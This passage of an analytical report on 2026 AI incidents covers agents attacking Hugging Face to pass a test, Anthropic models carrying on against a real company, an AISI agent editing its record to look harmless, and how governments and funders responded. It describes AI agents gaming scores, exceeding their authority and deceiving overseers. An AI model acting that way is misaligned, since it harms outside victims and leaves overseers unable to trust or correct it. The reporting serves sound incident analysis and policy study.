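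Cotra (2026), who investigated the incident, takes a much darker view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within about six months, leading agents will be able to keep a hidden, lasting foothold inside an AI company. The attack's scale and the agents' cooperation support her claim that this was worse than earlier cases. Her other claims depend on forecasts about later models, since the agents at Hugging Face were after a passing score and the investigation didn't examine whether they would have done anything more harmful.

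Anthropic's cases need different labels. Its prompts told the models they had no internet access, so a model that attacked a real company could reasonably think it was following instructions. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, which makes that case an accident. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its code on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that the internet wasn't real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on, though in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Its case is the hardest to call an accident, but "unclear" is probably the fairest label for both Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.

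The main AISI case is closer to misalignment. When someone challenged the agent's proposed code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that the models "took deliberate, deceptive actions they had not been asked to take". AISI is more cautious, because it can't tell when the agent understood that its actions were real. Faulty instructions had also made some tasks look impossible within the rules, although agents misbehaved in runs with correct instructions too.

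A company has an interest in how people classify its models' behaviour, and a configuration error sounds easier to fix than a misaligned model. Anthropic and AISI both plan to have METR review their incidents.

Whether the attack came from human misuse or a misaligned AI mattered much less to the victim, Hugging Face. When it published its account, its staff supposed that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight model. They reported the attack to the police. From the information they had, it looked like human misuse, and their repairs worked even though that was wrong. A response that relied on finding and punishing the culprit would have worked less well.

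### Which funders changed their stated threats?

AISI made the clearest change when it wrote in its incident report that harm may arise "not only when people deliberately misuse publicly available models" but also when capable agents in research settings exceed their authority. That goes beyond the deepfakes and cyberattacks that ministers cited when they announced the Systemic Safety Grants. But this statement about risk does not add a condition for grant applicants. AISI also still gives the public the same kind of advice, which is to use ordinary cybersecurity and be cautious about code from outsiders.

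The British government followed in October. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that it is preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems, and that Narayan warned of "failures or malicious use". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, from March 2025, had already invited research on how people could monitor autonomous AI systems and intervene when necessary. That research was about keeping control, while the new plans also cover what to do after an incident has begun.

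OpenAI changed less. It calls the Hugging Face attack misaligned behaviour and has promised more alignment work. But like its Daybreak announcements, its security advice to other organisations still centres on "threat actors", who it says will copy the agents' methods. Coefficient Giving had less reason to change which threats it funds work on, since it was already paying for work on misalignment. It funds Redwood Research (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*), so its earlier concern about misaligned AI helped make an independent investigation possible.

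In its late October budget, the British government announced £120 million more for AISI and £130 million for cyber defence, and named the dangers as "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". The cyber money includes £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend British systems, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The government will therefore have to decide how far to trust the agents doing this work, and who will check what they leave out.
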